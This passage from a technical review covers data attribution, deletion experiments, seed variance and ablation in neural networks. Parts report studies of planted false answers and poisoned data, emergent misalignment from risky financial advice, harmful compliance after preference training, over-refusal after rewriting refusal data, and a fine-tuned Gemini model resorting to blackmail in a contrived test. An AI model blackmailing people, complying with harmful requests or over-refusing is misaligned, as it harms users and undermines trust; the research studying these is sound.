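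Averaging scores over more seeds would make them more consistent, but only slowly. If the scores from two seeds have a correlation of 0.08, two averages would each need about 46 seeds to reach a correlation of 0.8. A weaker starting correlation would require more seeds.

The results for whole families were much more stable. Lee and colleagues took the most helpful 5% of blocks and the most harmful 5%, and compared each family's share of each group with its share of all the blocks. Before the skill appeared, worked examples were 2.8 times as common among the most helpful blocks as in the data as a whole, and 2.6 times as common among the most harmful. Primitive facts were about 2.1 times as common in both groups, while web text was less than a quarter as common in either. The patterns were similar with other seeds, batch sizes and optimizers, although the differences between families shrank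 once the model had mastered the skill.

A family can be prominent at both extremes when its scores vary widely around an average near zero. Suppose half of the blocks have scores with a standard deviation of 3, the other half have a standard deviation of 1, and both halves average zero. The first half will then make up nearly all of both the top 5% and the bottom 5%, which is nearly twice its expected share.

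The spread is probably wide because arithmetic blocks change the same weights that the model uses to answer the test problems. Such a block can raise or lower the test loss a lot, depending on the numbers it contains and the state of the model at that training step. Most web text has little effect in either direction.

#### Deleting a whole family

Lee and colleagues tested how much the model depended on each family by training it again from the point where the skill was just appearing. They removed 3,200 of 25,600 blocks and trained on the rest for eight passes, using three seeds for each choice of what to remove.

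| Blocks removed | Problems solved, average of three seeds |
|---|---|
| Random blocks | 148 |
| All worked examples | 0 |
| All primitive facts | 126 |
| All code traces | 139 |
| All verbal procedures | 144 |
| A quarter of the web text | 163 |

Without worked examples, the model solved none of the 200 problems with any seed. Part of the reason may be that no other family used the test's format. Models in the study solved up to 99% of some problems in formats they had trained on, but at most 2% of the same problems in ordinary English, so a model that had never seen the test format might fail even if it could calculate well. Primitive facts did not use the test format either, but the model still solved 22 fewer problems without them than after random deletion. The gain from removing web text is hard to interpret, because the removal also raised the share of arithmetic in the remaining data.

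The four arithmetic families rank in the same order in this table as they do by prominence among the most helpful blocks. With only four families, a perfect match would happen by chance one time in 24. Ranking them by prominence among the most harmful blocks also gives the same order, so a family's prominence among the most helpful or harmful blocks indicated how much it mattered, but not whether removing it would help or hurt.

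Adding up the block scores would not have predicted the collapse. Each family's average score was small and changed sign between windows. Each score also estimates the effect of removing one block while nearly all the others in its family remain, and the deletion experiment used eight passes over the data instead of two. The random-subset test could not have revealed the problem because each subset left out only 256 blocks, of which about 32 would have been worked examples, so the model could still learn the format from the other 3,168.

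## Deleting the highest-scoring data

Deleting the examples that score highest for a behaviour is a harder test of the scores than deleting random subsets. The highest-scoring examples tend to resemble one another because they scored highly for the same behaviour, and similar examples are likely to interact. Deleting them also changes the model more than deleting a random subset of the same size, and linear predictions become less accurate as the change grows.

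Selecting the highest-scoring examples also selects the largest overestimates, whereas in a random subset overestimates and underestimates mostly cancel out. Suppose the true effects of single examples follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and each score is the true effect plus an independent error with a standard deviation of 2. The correlation between scores and true effects is then 0.45. The top 10% of examples have an average score of 3.9, but their true effects average only 0.8. A developer who adds up their scores will expect five times the effect that retraining without them produces, even if the effects are perfectly additive.

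Deleting any data can weaken a behaviour because the model trains on less. Experimenters therefore need to compare each targeted deletion with a random deletion of the same size.

### Coherent groups in simple models

Early tests of influence functions mostly removed one example at a time. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019), Koh, Ang and colleagues removed groups of examples from the training data of logistic regression models. For each of five data sets, they built 1,700 groups, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the examples. In some groups the examples shared a feature or formed a cluster, and other groups consisted of the examples with the most influence on a test item. They chose the groups to make the influence functions' forecasts as inaccurate as possible.

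The forecasts still ranked the groups well, with a rank correlation of 0.89 to 0.99 between a group's summed influence and the actual effect of removing it. But the predicted effects were often far from the actual ones, and usually too small. Part of the correlation may reflect group size, since the largest groups were a hundred times as big as the smallest, and larger groups would tend to have larger predicted and actual effects. For groups that arose naturally, the rank correlation was 1 when each group contained the examples that one automatic rule had labelled, but between 0.77 and 0.86 when each contained the sentences that one paid worker had written.

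Koh and colleagues could not fully explain this success. They note that removing one example from a cluster might change little while removing the whole cluster changes a lot, as in the "either" game. They also constructed artificial data for which the forecast had the wrong sign. According to their analysis, a forecast underestimates the change most when few of the remaining examples resemble the deleted ones. The earlier line-fitting example, with three points at (1, 2) and one at (3, 2), shows how this can distort a ranking. The forecast change in slope from deleting the three identical points is −0.25, and the true change is −0.33. For deleting the distant point, the forecast is +0.25 and the true change is +1.

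Koh and colleagues left open whether their results would hold for neural networks.

### Filtering the fine-tuning data of OLMo 3

In July 2026, Rosser and Lee, supervised by Josh Engels and Neel Nanda, published a deletion experiment on OLMo 3, an openly released language model. They started with the 7-billion-weight version from before fine-tuning and trained it on about 25,000 documents, a 1% sample of OLMo 3's fine-tuning data. To save computation, they used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

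They chose seven behaviours that seemed to appear with fine-tuning:

- using bold text and other formatting
- presenting both sides of an issue
- referring to ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning liberal on political questions
- giving answers that favour the Chinese government
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

For each behaviour, another language model graded the replies to 100 questions. Rosser and Lee then scored every training document in several ways. Only EK-FAC, the approximate influence function, estimated the effect of changing a document's weight in training. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the network's internal activations, measured how much each document resembled replies that showed the behaviour. A language-model judge read and rated each document. An activation method measured whether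 fine-tuning had shifted the model's activations on a document in the same direction as on prompts that bring out the behaviour.

They deleted the top 10% of documents by each score, retrained from the same starting model, and compared the results with random deletion, then did the same with 25%. Targeted deletion reliably reduced only refusal, and the probe and the judge were most effective. For the other six behaviours, targeted deletion was generally no better than random. Deleting the probe's top-scoring documents seemed to reduce references to ethical frameworks, but that training run had largely failed, and the model's scores on all the other behaviours were also like those of the model without fine-tuning.

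The result for "your feelings are valid" is surprising because only about 0.2% of the documents contained "valid" together with a word like "feelings" or "concern". A 10% deletion removes about fifty times that many documents, so it could have included all of them, yet the retrained models used the phrase as often as before.

Rosser and Lee also tried more drastic changes to the data. When they trained only on coding problems, or only on reasoning and science problems, most of the behaviours still appeared, although bold text and validation of feelings were weaker. Refusal did not increase until they supplemented the coding data with the documents that the probe or the judge had scored highest for refusal, which is good evidence that those documents can cause it. When they removed the bold markers from the training data, the share of replies containing bold text did not fall. That measure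 could have missed a smaller change, because it counts a reply with one bold word the same as a reply full of them.

#### A test with a known source

Deletion might fail because the scoring methods don't work at all. To check this, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. Fine-tuning on bad advice in one narrow area can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. They used each method to choose 6,000 of the 12,000 documents to delete, then retrained.

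| Method of choosing deletions | Finance examples deleted | Misaligned replies |
|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Activation method | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 0% |

The evaluation used 800 replies per model, so the gap between EK-FAC and random deletion is only about one standard error. EK-FAC deleted more of the finance examples than the activation method did, but left twice as much misalignment. Either the finance examples it missed had an unusually strong effect, or the difference comes from noise between training runs.

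EK-FAC's failure on the seven behaviours is therefore weak evidence about whether they can be filtered out, since it also did poorly when half of the data caused the behaviour. The failures of the probe and the judge are more informative, because both methods passed this test. But the test was easy for them because the harmful examples came from one source and covered one subject, whereas a liberal lean might come from many slight hints.

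Rosser and Lee call their set-up a "speed-run" and list its small scale as a limitation. Their fine-tuned model gave usable answers in the role of an assistant 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the published OLMo 3 and 14.5% for the starting model. A brief LoRA run may mostly bring out what the starting model can already do. If so, full fine-tuning on a hundred times as much data might produce behaviours that are easier to trace to particular documents.

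### Rewriting the same examples

Deletion may also be a weak way to use a good ranking. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared deletion with changing what the high-scoring examples teach. They mainly studied abstention, in which the model declines to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They fine-tuned four models on 64,000 examples and used EK-FAC to find the 1,600 examples (2.5%) that should most encourage abstention and the 1,600 that should most discourage it.

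They then deleted each set, doubled its weight in training, or kept its prompts and replaced the responses with either abstentions or statements of willingness to comply. Every run used the same data order, so reshuffling could not explain the differences.

Deletion and doubling had unstable effects. They did not reliably work better than random selection, and they sometimes changed the model's behavior in the wrong direction. Deleting 5% of the data instead of 1.25% did not consistently increase the effect. Rewriting, in which Luo and colleagues replaced the selected responses with abstentions, worked much better. The table gives the share of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained after rewriting.

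| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Most encouraging rewritten | Most discouraging rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35% | 39% | 43% | 49% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 48% | 48% | 56% | 63% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42% | 47% | 63% | 49% |
| OLMo2-7B | 47% | 50% | 60% | 63% |

Some of the extra abstentions were mistakes. In OLMo2-7B, the share of abstentions that were appropriate fell from 77% to 68% after the most discouraging examples were rewritten.

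A second experiment, on refusing harmful requests, gave a similar contrast. OLMo2-7B had a safety score of 0.79 on one set of harmful prompts. Deleting the examples that should most encourage refusal lowered the score to 0.78, and so did deleting those that should most discourage it. Rewriting the encouraging examples as refusals raised the score to 0.88, while rewriting random examples left it at about 0.80. The higher score again came with over-refusal, as a score for handling harmless prompts that sound dangerous fell from 0.52 to 0.25.

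Rewriting the responses shows that the ranking contains useful information, but it does not test the influence forecast, which concerns the original response. Examples at both ends of the ranking often involved unanswerable questions, much as worked examples were common among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks in the arithmetic study. The scores seem to identify the prompts for which the response matters, without predicting the effect of removing the whole example.

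This may also be why the rankings agreed across models. OLMo2-1B and OLMo2-7B shared 41.5% of their 1,600 most encouraging examples, compared with 2.5% expected by chance. In the arithmetic study, by contrast, changing the seed removed nearly all agreement about single blocks, and only the patterns for whole families remained. If an example's subject largely determines its rank, models trained on the same broad mixture can produce similar lists of examples to rewrite, even if deleting any one example would affect each model differently.

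### Deletions that worked

Targeted deletion has been more successful with planted facts. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) tried to remove a model's false answers, which they had planted in its training data. They chose 20 entities, such as Microsoft, and collected questions whose answer was one of those entities. In half of the training examples for each entity, they replaced the right answer with a particular wrong one, such as Google. They then deleted the ten highest-scoring examples per entity and retrained.

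With Llama 3.1-8B, deleting the examples whose gradients were closest in direction to those of the test questions cut the rate of planted answers to 1%. The rate was 23% after deleting the examples that scored highest under LESS, and 27% under BM25, a keyword search that doesn't use the model. With the smaller Pythia-1B, the rates were closer, at 12% for LESS, 16% for EK-FAC and 18% for BM25.

Jiao and colleagues tested only questions on which the original model had given the planted answer five times out of five, so all of these rates started at 100%. Some answers would probably have changed after retraining even with no deletion, and the comparison does not include random deletion. The differences between methods are better evidence, because the questions and the number of deletions were the same. The planted answer survived 1% of the time with one method and 27% with another. Each entity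 had about 60 corrupted examples on average, so deleting ten left most of them in place. The examples ranked highest by the best methods must have mattered more to these questions than the rest did.

Jiao and colleagues also mixed fewer than 100 unsafe examples into 10,000 harmless ones. On one set of prompts, 86% of Llama 3.1-8B's answers were fully unsafe. Deleting the 30 examples with the highest LESS scores reduced this to 72%, compared with 62% for a model that had not been trained on the unsafe examples. The measurements were noisy. On another set of prompts, deleting 30 examples chosen by a different method raised the rate from 60% to 74%.

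When safe refusals to similar prompts were added to the data, LESS became worse at finding the unsafe examples. Its score on a detection measure where 1 is perfect fell from 0.63 to 0.37, while the score for WildGuard, a classifier built to recognise unsafe text, barely changed (0.83 to 0.82). A developer who deleted the examples that LESS scored highest might therefore remove the refusals that keep the model safe.

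*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports a success with a behaviour that nobody had planted. Preference training teaches a model to favour the accepted response in each pair over the rejected one. After this training, OLMo 2 7B complied with some harmful requests it had previously refused, provided they came with a formatting instruction such as a word limit. The researchers used a probe to rank the 378,000 pairs. Deleting the top 30,000 and retraining cut the rate of harmful replies by 63%. This was a larger reduction than LESS or a language-model judge achieved, although both did better than the probe for the smallest deletions.

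Many of the top pairs were labelled in an obviously wrong way, with the accepted response complying with a harmful request and the rejected one refusing. Swapping the two labels cut harmful replies by 78%, more than deleting the pairs did. Deleting all the data from four of the 20 models that had generated the responses cut harmful replies by 84%. As with refusal in OLMo 3, a content-based method could identify the source of this behaviour.

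### Why deletion fails

One explanation for the failures is that the remaining documents teach the same behaviour as the deleted ones, so retraining brings it back. This redundancy should become more common as data sets grow, and the effect of removing a single image can disappear in a large enough collection.

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* studies redundancy directly by fine-tuning a model on made-up facts, such as a function that always returns the same value. When each fact appeared in one document, TRAK found about 90% of the documents it should have. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, it found less than 10%, and EK-FAC's share fell from 70% to 45%. Adding documents that resembled the test questions but concerned other functions reduced TRAK's share to nearly zero.

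If 50 documents state the same fact, a low score for one of them may be correct, since removing only that document should change little. But a developer who wants to remove the fact has to find all 50. Redundancy can defeat filtering because it makes the relevant documents harder to find and lets the model learn the fact from any that remain.

But the scores can also be poor for reasons unrelated to redundancy. The usual training loss gives little weight to words that the model already predicts confidently. If *p* is the probability of the correct word, the gradient of the loss contains a factor of 1 − *p*, so a word predicted with 99% confidence counts for a hundredth of what it would without that factor, even though it may be the word that states the fact. The benchmark's creators removed the factor by taking gradients of the log-odds instead, then deleted the top documents from an existing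 collection of real facts and retrained. At the largest deletion size, accuracy fell by 40% instead of 8% for TRAK. For EK-FAC, it fell by 46% instead of 30% when they also used only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. The training data and the number of deletions were the same, so TRAK's original weakness came from its scores.

A behaviour may also have been present before fine-tuning. OLMo 3's earlier training included instruction and reasoning data, some of it from a collection later reused for fine-tuning. Rosser and Lee cut off the published model's replies just before a behaviour appeared and had the model from before fine-tuning continue them. This earlier model showed most of the behaviours, but refusal and validation of feelings seemed to come from fine-tuning. In another test, they started from a version of OLMo 3 that had not been trained on the earlier instruction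 and reasoning data. Filtering then worked somewhat better, especially for validation of feelings at 10%.

A trait's presence in the model before fine-tuning can't explain every failure to remove it. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (2026) studies supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a student model learns from responses that a teacher model wrote. The student was Gemini 3 Flash before fine-tuning. The fine-tuned version of Gemini 3 Flash sometimes doubted that the year was 2026, and resorted to blackmail in a contrived test. The researchers trained the student on 10,000 prompts from OLMo's data, with responses from different teachers. Both traits persisted when the responses came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when they came from OLMo's data, so the traits depended on the fine-tuning data.

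The researchers then looked for the prompts responsible for date confusion. Dropping the 734 prompts for which either teacher's response mentioned a date had almost no effect, but keeping them and replacing Gemini's responses with OLMo's eliminated the confusion. The same thing happened with blackmail and 540 prompts that involved role-play. Gemini's responses to the remaining prompts were evidently enough to sustain each trait, unless the student was also trained on OLMo's responses to the most relevant prompts. Google DeepMind concludes that attribution based on removing a few examples works poorly when any large enough subset of the data can cause the behaviour.

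Two experiments would help distinguish between the explanations for a particular behaviour. The table lists the results to expect for each explanation if it alone applies.

| Experiment | Redundancy | Already present | Poor estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use better scores to delete an equally large set | Behaviour stays | Behaviour stays | Behaviour falls |
| Fine-tune only on unrelated tasks, with responses from a source that lacks the behaviour | Behaviour does not appear | Behaviour appears | Behaviour does not appear |

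The finance experiment belongs in the first row. Deleting the documents the judge chose removed the misalignment. EK-FAC did poorly with the same number of deletions, and its poor estimates were the cause. If the judge's choices had failed too, the result would be harder to interpret, because a better method might still find a set that works.

The coding-only experiment on OLMo 3 comes close to the second row, but even its coding solutions could have carried traces of other language models' tendencies, because those models generated the responses in the fine-tuning collection. Training the same starting model on coding solutions written by people would be a cleaner test. If it still leaned liberal or presented both sides, the behaviour must already have been in the starting model, and no filter on the fine-tuning data could be expected to remove it.

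## Experiments that vary seeds and data order

A seed can be fixed but not deleted, so the prediction to test is how much fixing it reduces the spread of results between runs. If a source of randomness accounts for 80% of the variance, fixing it may or may not remove 80% of the variance, depending on how the experimenters calculated that share.

### Two experimental designs

In a one-at-a-time design, experimenters train many models while varying only one source of randomness, then compare the spread of those models with the spread when every source varies. In a crossed design, they train a model for every combination, such as 100 models for ten sets of initial weights and ten data orders.

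Suppose only the initial weights and the data order vary. The total variance is then *W* + *D* + *I*, where *W* is the main effect of the weights, *D* is the main effect of the data order and *I* is their interaction. Varying the weights alone produces *W* + *I* on average. Fixing the weights leaves *D* + *I*, so it removes only *W*. An experiment that varies one source at a time therefore estimates that source's total share, but fixing the source removes only its first-order share. If all the variance comes from the interaction, varying either source alone produces the full variance and fixing either one removes none of it.

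These results are averages, but experiments that vary one source at a time usually fix the others at a single arbitrary value. If the separate variances add up to more than the total, the surplus may come from interaction, an unusual fixed value or too few runs. Only a grid measures interaction directly, because it shows whether the weights that do best with one data order also do best with the others.

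A grid with one run per cell cannot separate interaction from randomness that the seeds do not control, but repeated runs can. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of agents trained in small simulated worlds, evaluates the same agents on the same maps several times. It can therefore distinguish a seed that is better on every map from one that suits particular maps, and both from luck in a single evaluation.

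### When one source produces the whole spread

The best-known one-at-a-time results come from Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*. Jordan trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with separate seeds for the initial weights, the data order and the augmentation. The table gives the standard deviation of test accuracy, in percentage points, for two lengths of training. (An epoch is one pass through the training data.)

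| Training length | All three vary | Only initial weights vary | Ratio of variances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 epochs | 0.45 | 0.38 | 71% |
| 64 epochs | 0.160 | 0.158 | 98% |

In the short runs, fixing the data order and augmentation removed more than a quarter of the variance. In the long runs it removed about 2%, which was not statistically significant even with 4,000 runs per condition. In 64-epoch runs, varying only the data order or only the augmentation produced about as much variance as varying all three.

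If varying any one of the three sources alone produces about 98% of the variance, then any component that does not involve all three must be close to zero. Nearly all of the variance therefore comes from the three-way interaction, so 98% cannot be counted as a separate share for each source. The invented table of two sets of weights and two data orders had the same structure with two factors. A laboratory that fixes the initial weights but still reshuffles the data should expect almost no reduction in the noise of its comparisons.

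Jordan's experiment followed up on one by Summers and Dinneen (2021). In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, they trained 100 classifiers on CIFAR-10 for each source of nondeterminism.

| What varied | Standard deviation of accuracy | Ratio to full variance |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.23 | 78% |
| Data order | 0.25 | 92% |
| Augmentation | 0.23 | 78% |
| Low-level GPU operations | 0.22 | 72% |
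| All of the above | 0.26 | 100% |
| One bit of one initial weight | 0.21 | 65% |

The first four ratios add up to about 320%. Their differences are within the margin of error, so the table does not show that data order matters most. For the last row, Summers and Dinneen changed one randomly chosen weight in each run by the smallest amount the computer could represent. This change "accounts for" 65% of the variance by the one-at-a-time measure, but nobody would expect training to become repeatable if developers held that one bit constant and let everything else vary.

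### How tiny differences grow

Each training step computes its update from the current weights. If two runs differ in one weight, their next updates differ slightly, and these differences can build up over thousands of steps. In one pair of runs that started with a one-bit difference in their weights, Summers and Dinneen found that accuracy differed by 0.18 percentage points after one epoch, 2.33 after two and 10.42 after three. By the end, both models were about 90% accurate. Across many runs with one-bit changes, pairs of finished models disagreed on 10.6% of the test images, almost the same as the 10.7% for models with entirely different initial weights.

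By contrast, a one-bit change altered none of the test predictions of linear models, whose loss has a single lowest point. Adding one hidden layer was enough to make training unstable.

This growth explains why the separate variances do not add up. Any source of variation that changes the weights, even slightly, can trigger it, and a second source then adds little. When Jordan multiplied a single weight by 1.001 at the start of short runs, the altered and unaltered models disagreed on 7.0–7.5% of test images, compared with about 8.5% for models with different seeds. The rates differed because the runs ended before small differences had grown fully. After 128 epochs, the rates were 5.14% for the altered weight and 5.19% for different seeds.

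In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) studied when training is most sensitive to small changes. They copied a partly trained network, changed one copy slightly, and continued training both with identical data and random draws. Changing a single weight very early reliably led the copies to different solutions, but the same change later did not. The distance between the copies did not grow exponentially, unlike in a simple model of chaos. Using wider networks and raising the learning rate more slowly at the start made training more stable but did not remove the early sensitivity.

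Summers and Dinneen, by contrast, found nearly the full spread even when they introduced randomness only after 50 of 500 epochs. The findings are compatible because Kwok and colleagues made one small change, while Summers and Dinneen continued the randomness for the remaining 450 epochs.

In experiments by Kwok and colleagues, pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than networks with random initial weights, although further pretraining sometimes made language models less stable. Findings about how seeds affect networks trained from scratch may therefore not hold for fine-tuning.

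Small differences in the weights also do not always affect the behaviour being measured. Dufour and colleagues found that rounding on parallel hardware alone gave their image generators' quality score a standard deviation of 0.047, compared with 0.438 when all the seeds varied. Rounding alone therefore produced about 1% of the variance, whereas low-level GPU operations alone produced 72% in the classifiers that Summers and Dinneen studied. The seeds must therefore have affected the image generators in ways that rounding could not.

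### Newer one-at-a-time results

*Pre-training under infinite compute* combined the predictions of several language models trained with different seeds. Varying only the initial weights or only the data order gave most of the benefit of varying both. Combining models helps only if they make different errors, so either change alone was enough to produce substantially different models.

The three variances that Dufour and colleagues measured separately add up to about 30% more than the total variance. Because the sum counts an interaction once for each source involved, this surplus would mean that interactions make up between 15% and 30% of the total. But with about 25 runs per condition, the standard error of the sum is over 40 percentage points, so the surplus alone is weak evidence of interaction.

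### Results from grids

Dufour and colleagues also trained models from each of ten sets of initial weights with each of 15 pairings of data order and training noise. They then ranked the ten sets within each pairing. The average correlation between two of these rankings was 0.36, so some initial weights tended to be better, but the same set could be among the best three in one pairing and the worst three in another. If we treat 0.36 as an ordinary correlation, roughly a third of the variance within a pairing comes from the initial weights alone, and most of the rest comes from their interaction with the pairing. This is much better evidence of interaction than the 30% surplus.

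The largest grid of this kind comes from *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020), in which Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, on four classification tasks. Only the final layer, 0.0006% of the weights, started from random values. For three of the tasks, they trained with every combination of 25 sets of these values and 25 data orders. For the fourth, sentiment classification, they used 15 of each. The table gives the standard deviation of the validation score over the whole grid, and the average standard deviation when either the initial values or the data order is held fixed.

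| Task | Both vary | Initial weights fixed | Data order fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | 0.061 | 0.058 | 0.059 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.069 | 0.066 | 0.067 |
| Grammaticality | 0.101 | 0.090 | 0.095 |
| Sentiment | 0.0028 | 0.0028 | 0.0024 |

Fixing the initial weights removed about 10% of the variance on paraphrases and 21% on grammaticality. Fixing the data order removed about 6% and 12%. These figures are approximate because the published values are rounded. The remaining two thirds or more of the variance comes from interaction between the two sources and from anything the two seeds did not control. If an experiment on paraphrases had varied one source at a time, each would have appeared to account for roughly 90% or more of the variance, even though fixing either one removes at most a tenth.

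Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, varied the content of the training data as well as the seed. They retrained an agent that operates websites from screenshots, trying to correct one mistake on each of three tasks, such as continuing to click after completing an order. For each task, they collected three separate batches of training data and trained with eight seeds on each batch.

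The training seed accounted for at most 10% of the variance in success on any task. The batch of data accounted for 16–22% on the two easier tasks and 48% on the hardest, where the agent had to click a particular filter. The low figure for the seed is consistent with Jordan's 98% because Sahu and Pandey report a main effect, the variance that fixing the seed would remove on average, while Jordan's figure also includes every interaction involving the varied source.

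Much of the remaining variance is residual, which makes up a third to a half of the total. Sahu and Pandey attribute the residual to randomness between runs, but they trained only once for each combination of batch and seed, so it also includes any interaction between the two. For example, some seeds might work well only with some batches. Repeating the training with the same batch and seed would show how much of the residual is interaction. The 48% is a rough estimate because it is based on three batches.

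The result depends heavily on what counts as a new batch, as we would expect from Lewontin's argument about populations. When Sahu and Pandey drew subsets from one batch instead of collecting new data, the standard deviation on the hardest task fell from 0.36 to 0.18. None of the 24 runs on these subsets failed badly, compared with 3 of 10 on independently collected data. Using only subsets would have made the choice of data seem much less important.

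### Switching randomness off

A seed has no "absent" value, but developers can switch off some of the processes it controls. In *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms*, Raste, Singh and colleagues (2022) trained small neural networks on four tabular data sets, such as house prices and bike rentals. They compared ordinary training with training without dropout or data reshuffling, which involves far fewer random draws.

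The spread between seeds, measured by the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the results), was larger in the restricted version on all four data sets. For house prices, it rose from 0.005 to 0.012. Raste and colleagues suggest that dropout and shuffling help training reach better and more stable results. They tuned each version's settings separately, which may explain some of the difference. Still, no percentage of variance could have predicted this increase, because fixing a random process and removing it are different changes to training.

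### Can developers reuse a good seed?

Scores can differ so much between runs that researchers may want to search for a good seed. On the task of judging whether one sentence implies another, the best of Dodge and colleagues' 625 models scored 77.3% on the validation data, compared with about 70% in earlier publications using the same model. A high score justifies reusing the seed only if the seed is good in any run that uses it. The run may instead have been lucky with those particular test questions, or it may have produced a better model from a seed that wouldn't help in other runs.

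Jordan found that the first explanation accounts for nearly all the variation in long CIFAR-10 runs. Jordan trained 60,000 models with different seeds and split the test images in half. The quarter of models that scored highest on the first half were only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the second. The best model on the first half was no better than average on the second.

The reason is that changing the seed affects errors on different images almost independently. If errors were fully independent, and each model's chance of getting an image wrong equaled the share of all models that did, accuracy on the 10,000 test images would have a standard deviation of 0.145 percentage points, compared with the observed 0.149. Subtracting the variances leaves a standard deviation of about 0.03 points for real differences in quality between models, which accounts for 5% of the observed variance.

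Behaviour on a single item can still vary a lot between seeds. For example, 36% of the models classified one test image correctly. This variation is part of the irreducible error that no data score can predict.

Jordan found two exceptions in which the models really did differ in quality. The first was fine-tuning the large version of BERT on the paraphrase task. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.24 points across models, and an estimated 2.08 points would persist on new test data. For the smaller version of BERT, the figures were 0.80 and 0.21. The second was testing on data unlike the training data. Classifiers trained on ordinary photographs differed far more in underlying accuracy on sketches (a standard deviation of 0.257 points) than on photographs (0.034).

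Dodge and colleagues used the large version of BERT, so many of their lucky runs probably were better models. They also report that some seeds were better than others on average, and they tested the difference between the best and the worst for significance. But 25 seeds form 300 pairs, and choosing the most extreme pair makes a small p-value likely. After a standard correction for this, only the results for initial weights on paraphrases and data order on sentiment remain significant at the 5% level.

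Good initial weights may also transfer between tasks. The same set came first on two of the four tasks, second on another and third on the last. On the smaller data sets, good seeds did better partly because training failed less often, and a seed that helps avoid failure could plausibly help on more than one task.

In image generation, Dufour and colleagues found that trained models differed in quality, but that a seed's advantage carried over only partly to other training runs. Retraining changed the quality score 3.2 times as much as generating new images from the same model did, so a good model tended to stay good on new images. But the initial weights with the best average came first in only 5 of the 15 pairings. That is more than the 1.5 expected by chance, but a developer who reused those weights would usually find that another of the ten sets did better.

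The ranking of seeds also changed with the length of training and how quality was measured. The correlation between rankings at 200,000 and 2 million steps ranged from 0.39 to 0.61, depending on model size. When Dufour and colleagues tuned a setting that controls how closely images follow their requested category, 8 of 25 seeds moved at least five places. A developer who finds a good model can therefore keep it, but can rely much less on its seed to give good results under different conditions. The rankings of training blocks in the arithmetic study were similarly specific to one run.

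### Seeds that lead to different behaviours

A standard deviation can be misleading if the seed determines which of two groups a model falls into. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained models with many different seeds on addition and tested them on problems longer than those in training. At many model sizes, one group of seeds did well and another did poorly, with few in between. Depending on the seed, ability could therefore seem to appear suddenly or improve smoothly as models grew.

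Sahu and Pandey found a similar pattern on their hardest task. About 60% of runs had a success rate near 0.80 and the rest were near 0.09. The average would be about 0.52, which describes neither group. The evidence for two groups is only suggestive, since it comes from ten runs and has a p-value of 0.07. In an earlier draft, Sahu and Pandey concluded from 0 successes in 14 that training could not correct this mistake, but later runs with five seeds had success rates from 0 to 0.86.

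If deleting data moved 10% of runs from the good group to the bad one, the average success rate would fall by only 0.07, so a forecast of the average alone would not show that those runs had changed groups.

Language-model pretraining seems steadier overall. *PolyPythias* (2025), which covers fifty pretraining runs of different sizes and seeds, reports that language modelling was largely stable, with some outliers. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares the next-word probabilities of models trained with different seeds. The models became more alike early in training, diverged sharply, and then slowly became more alike again. Larger models regained their similarity faster, and the smaller ones never fully regained it.

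Agreement between models with different seeds also developed faster and more reliably for frequent words, and for function words such as "the" and "of", than for rare words and content words. An average over all words may therefore understate how much the seed matters for an unusual phrase such as "little goblin".

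## Ablating components of a trained network

Seeds and training examples affect a model only during training, so checking their scores usually requires retraining. Checking a component's score takes much less compute, because researchers can switch off the component in a trained network in a single run.

### What a component writes

A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, keeps a long list of numbers for each position in the text, called the residual stream. Attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers read the stream and add their outputs to it. A head brings in information from earlier positions, while an MLP layer uses thousands of neurons to process each position separately. After the last layer, the model normalises the stream, rescaling it to a standard size, and multiplies it by a stored vector for each word to get that word's logit.

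Since the components only add to the stream, each logit is a sum with one term per component, as long as the scale factor stays fixed. Direct logit attribution calculates these terms. Suppose a model has to finish the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the behaviour is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A head's direct score is:

*v* · *d* / σ

Here *v* is the head's output at the last position, *d* is Mary's stored vector minus John's, and σ is the scale factor. The scores of all the components, plus a term for the last word of the prompt, add up to the logit difference apart from a constant, so they can serve as shares of credit. But *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) points out that direct scores leave out any effect that passes through later layers. An early head that affects the output only through later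 heads can have a direct score of zero, even if the model fails without it.

### Direct, indirect and total effects

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, distinguish three effects of changing a component's output:

- **Direct effect:** the change in behaviour if every other component keeps its original output.
- **Indirect effect:** the change if the component keeps its original output, but later components take the outputs they would have had after the change.
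- **Total effect:** the change if the later components are free to respond. Ablation measures this one.

For example, a head might add 3 to the logit difference, and ablating it might cause a later head to raise its contribution from 1 to 3. The direct effect is then −3, the indirect effect is +2 and the total effect is −1. The direct score correctly describes what the head writes, but it is three times the drop in logit difference when the head is ablated.

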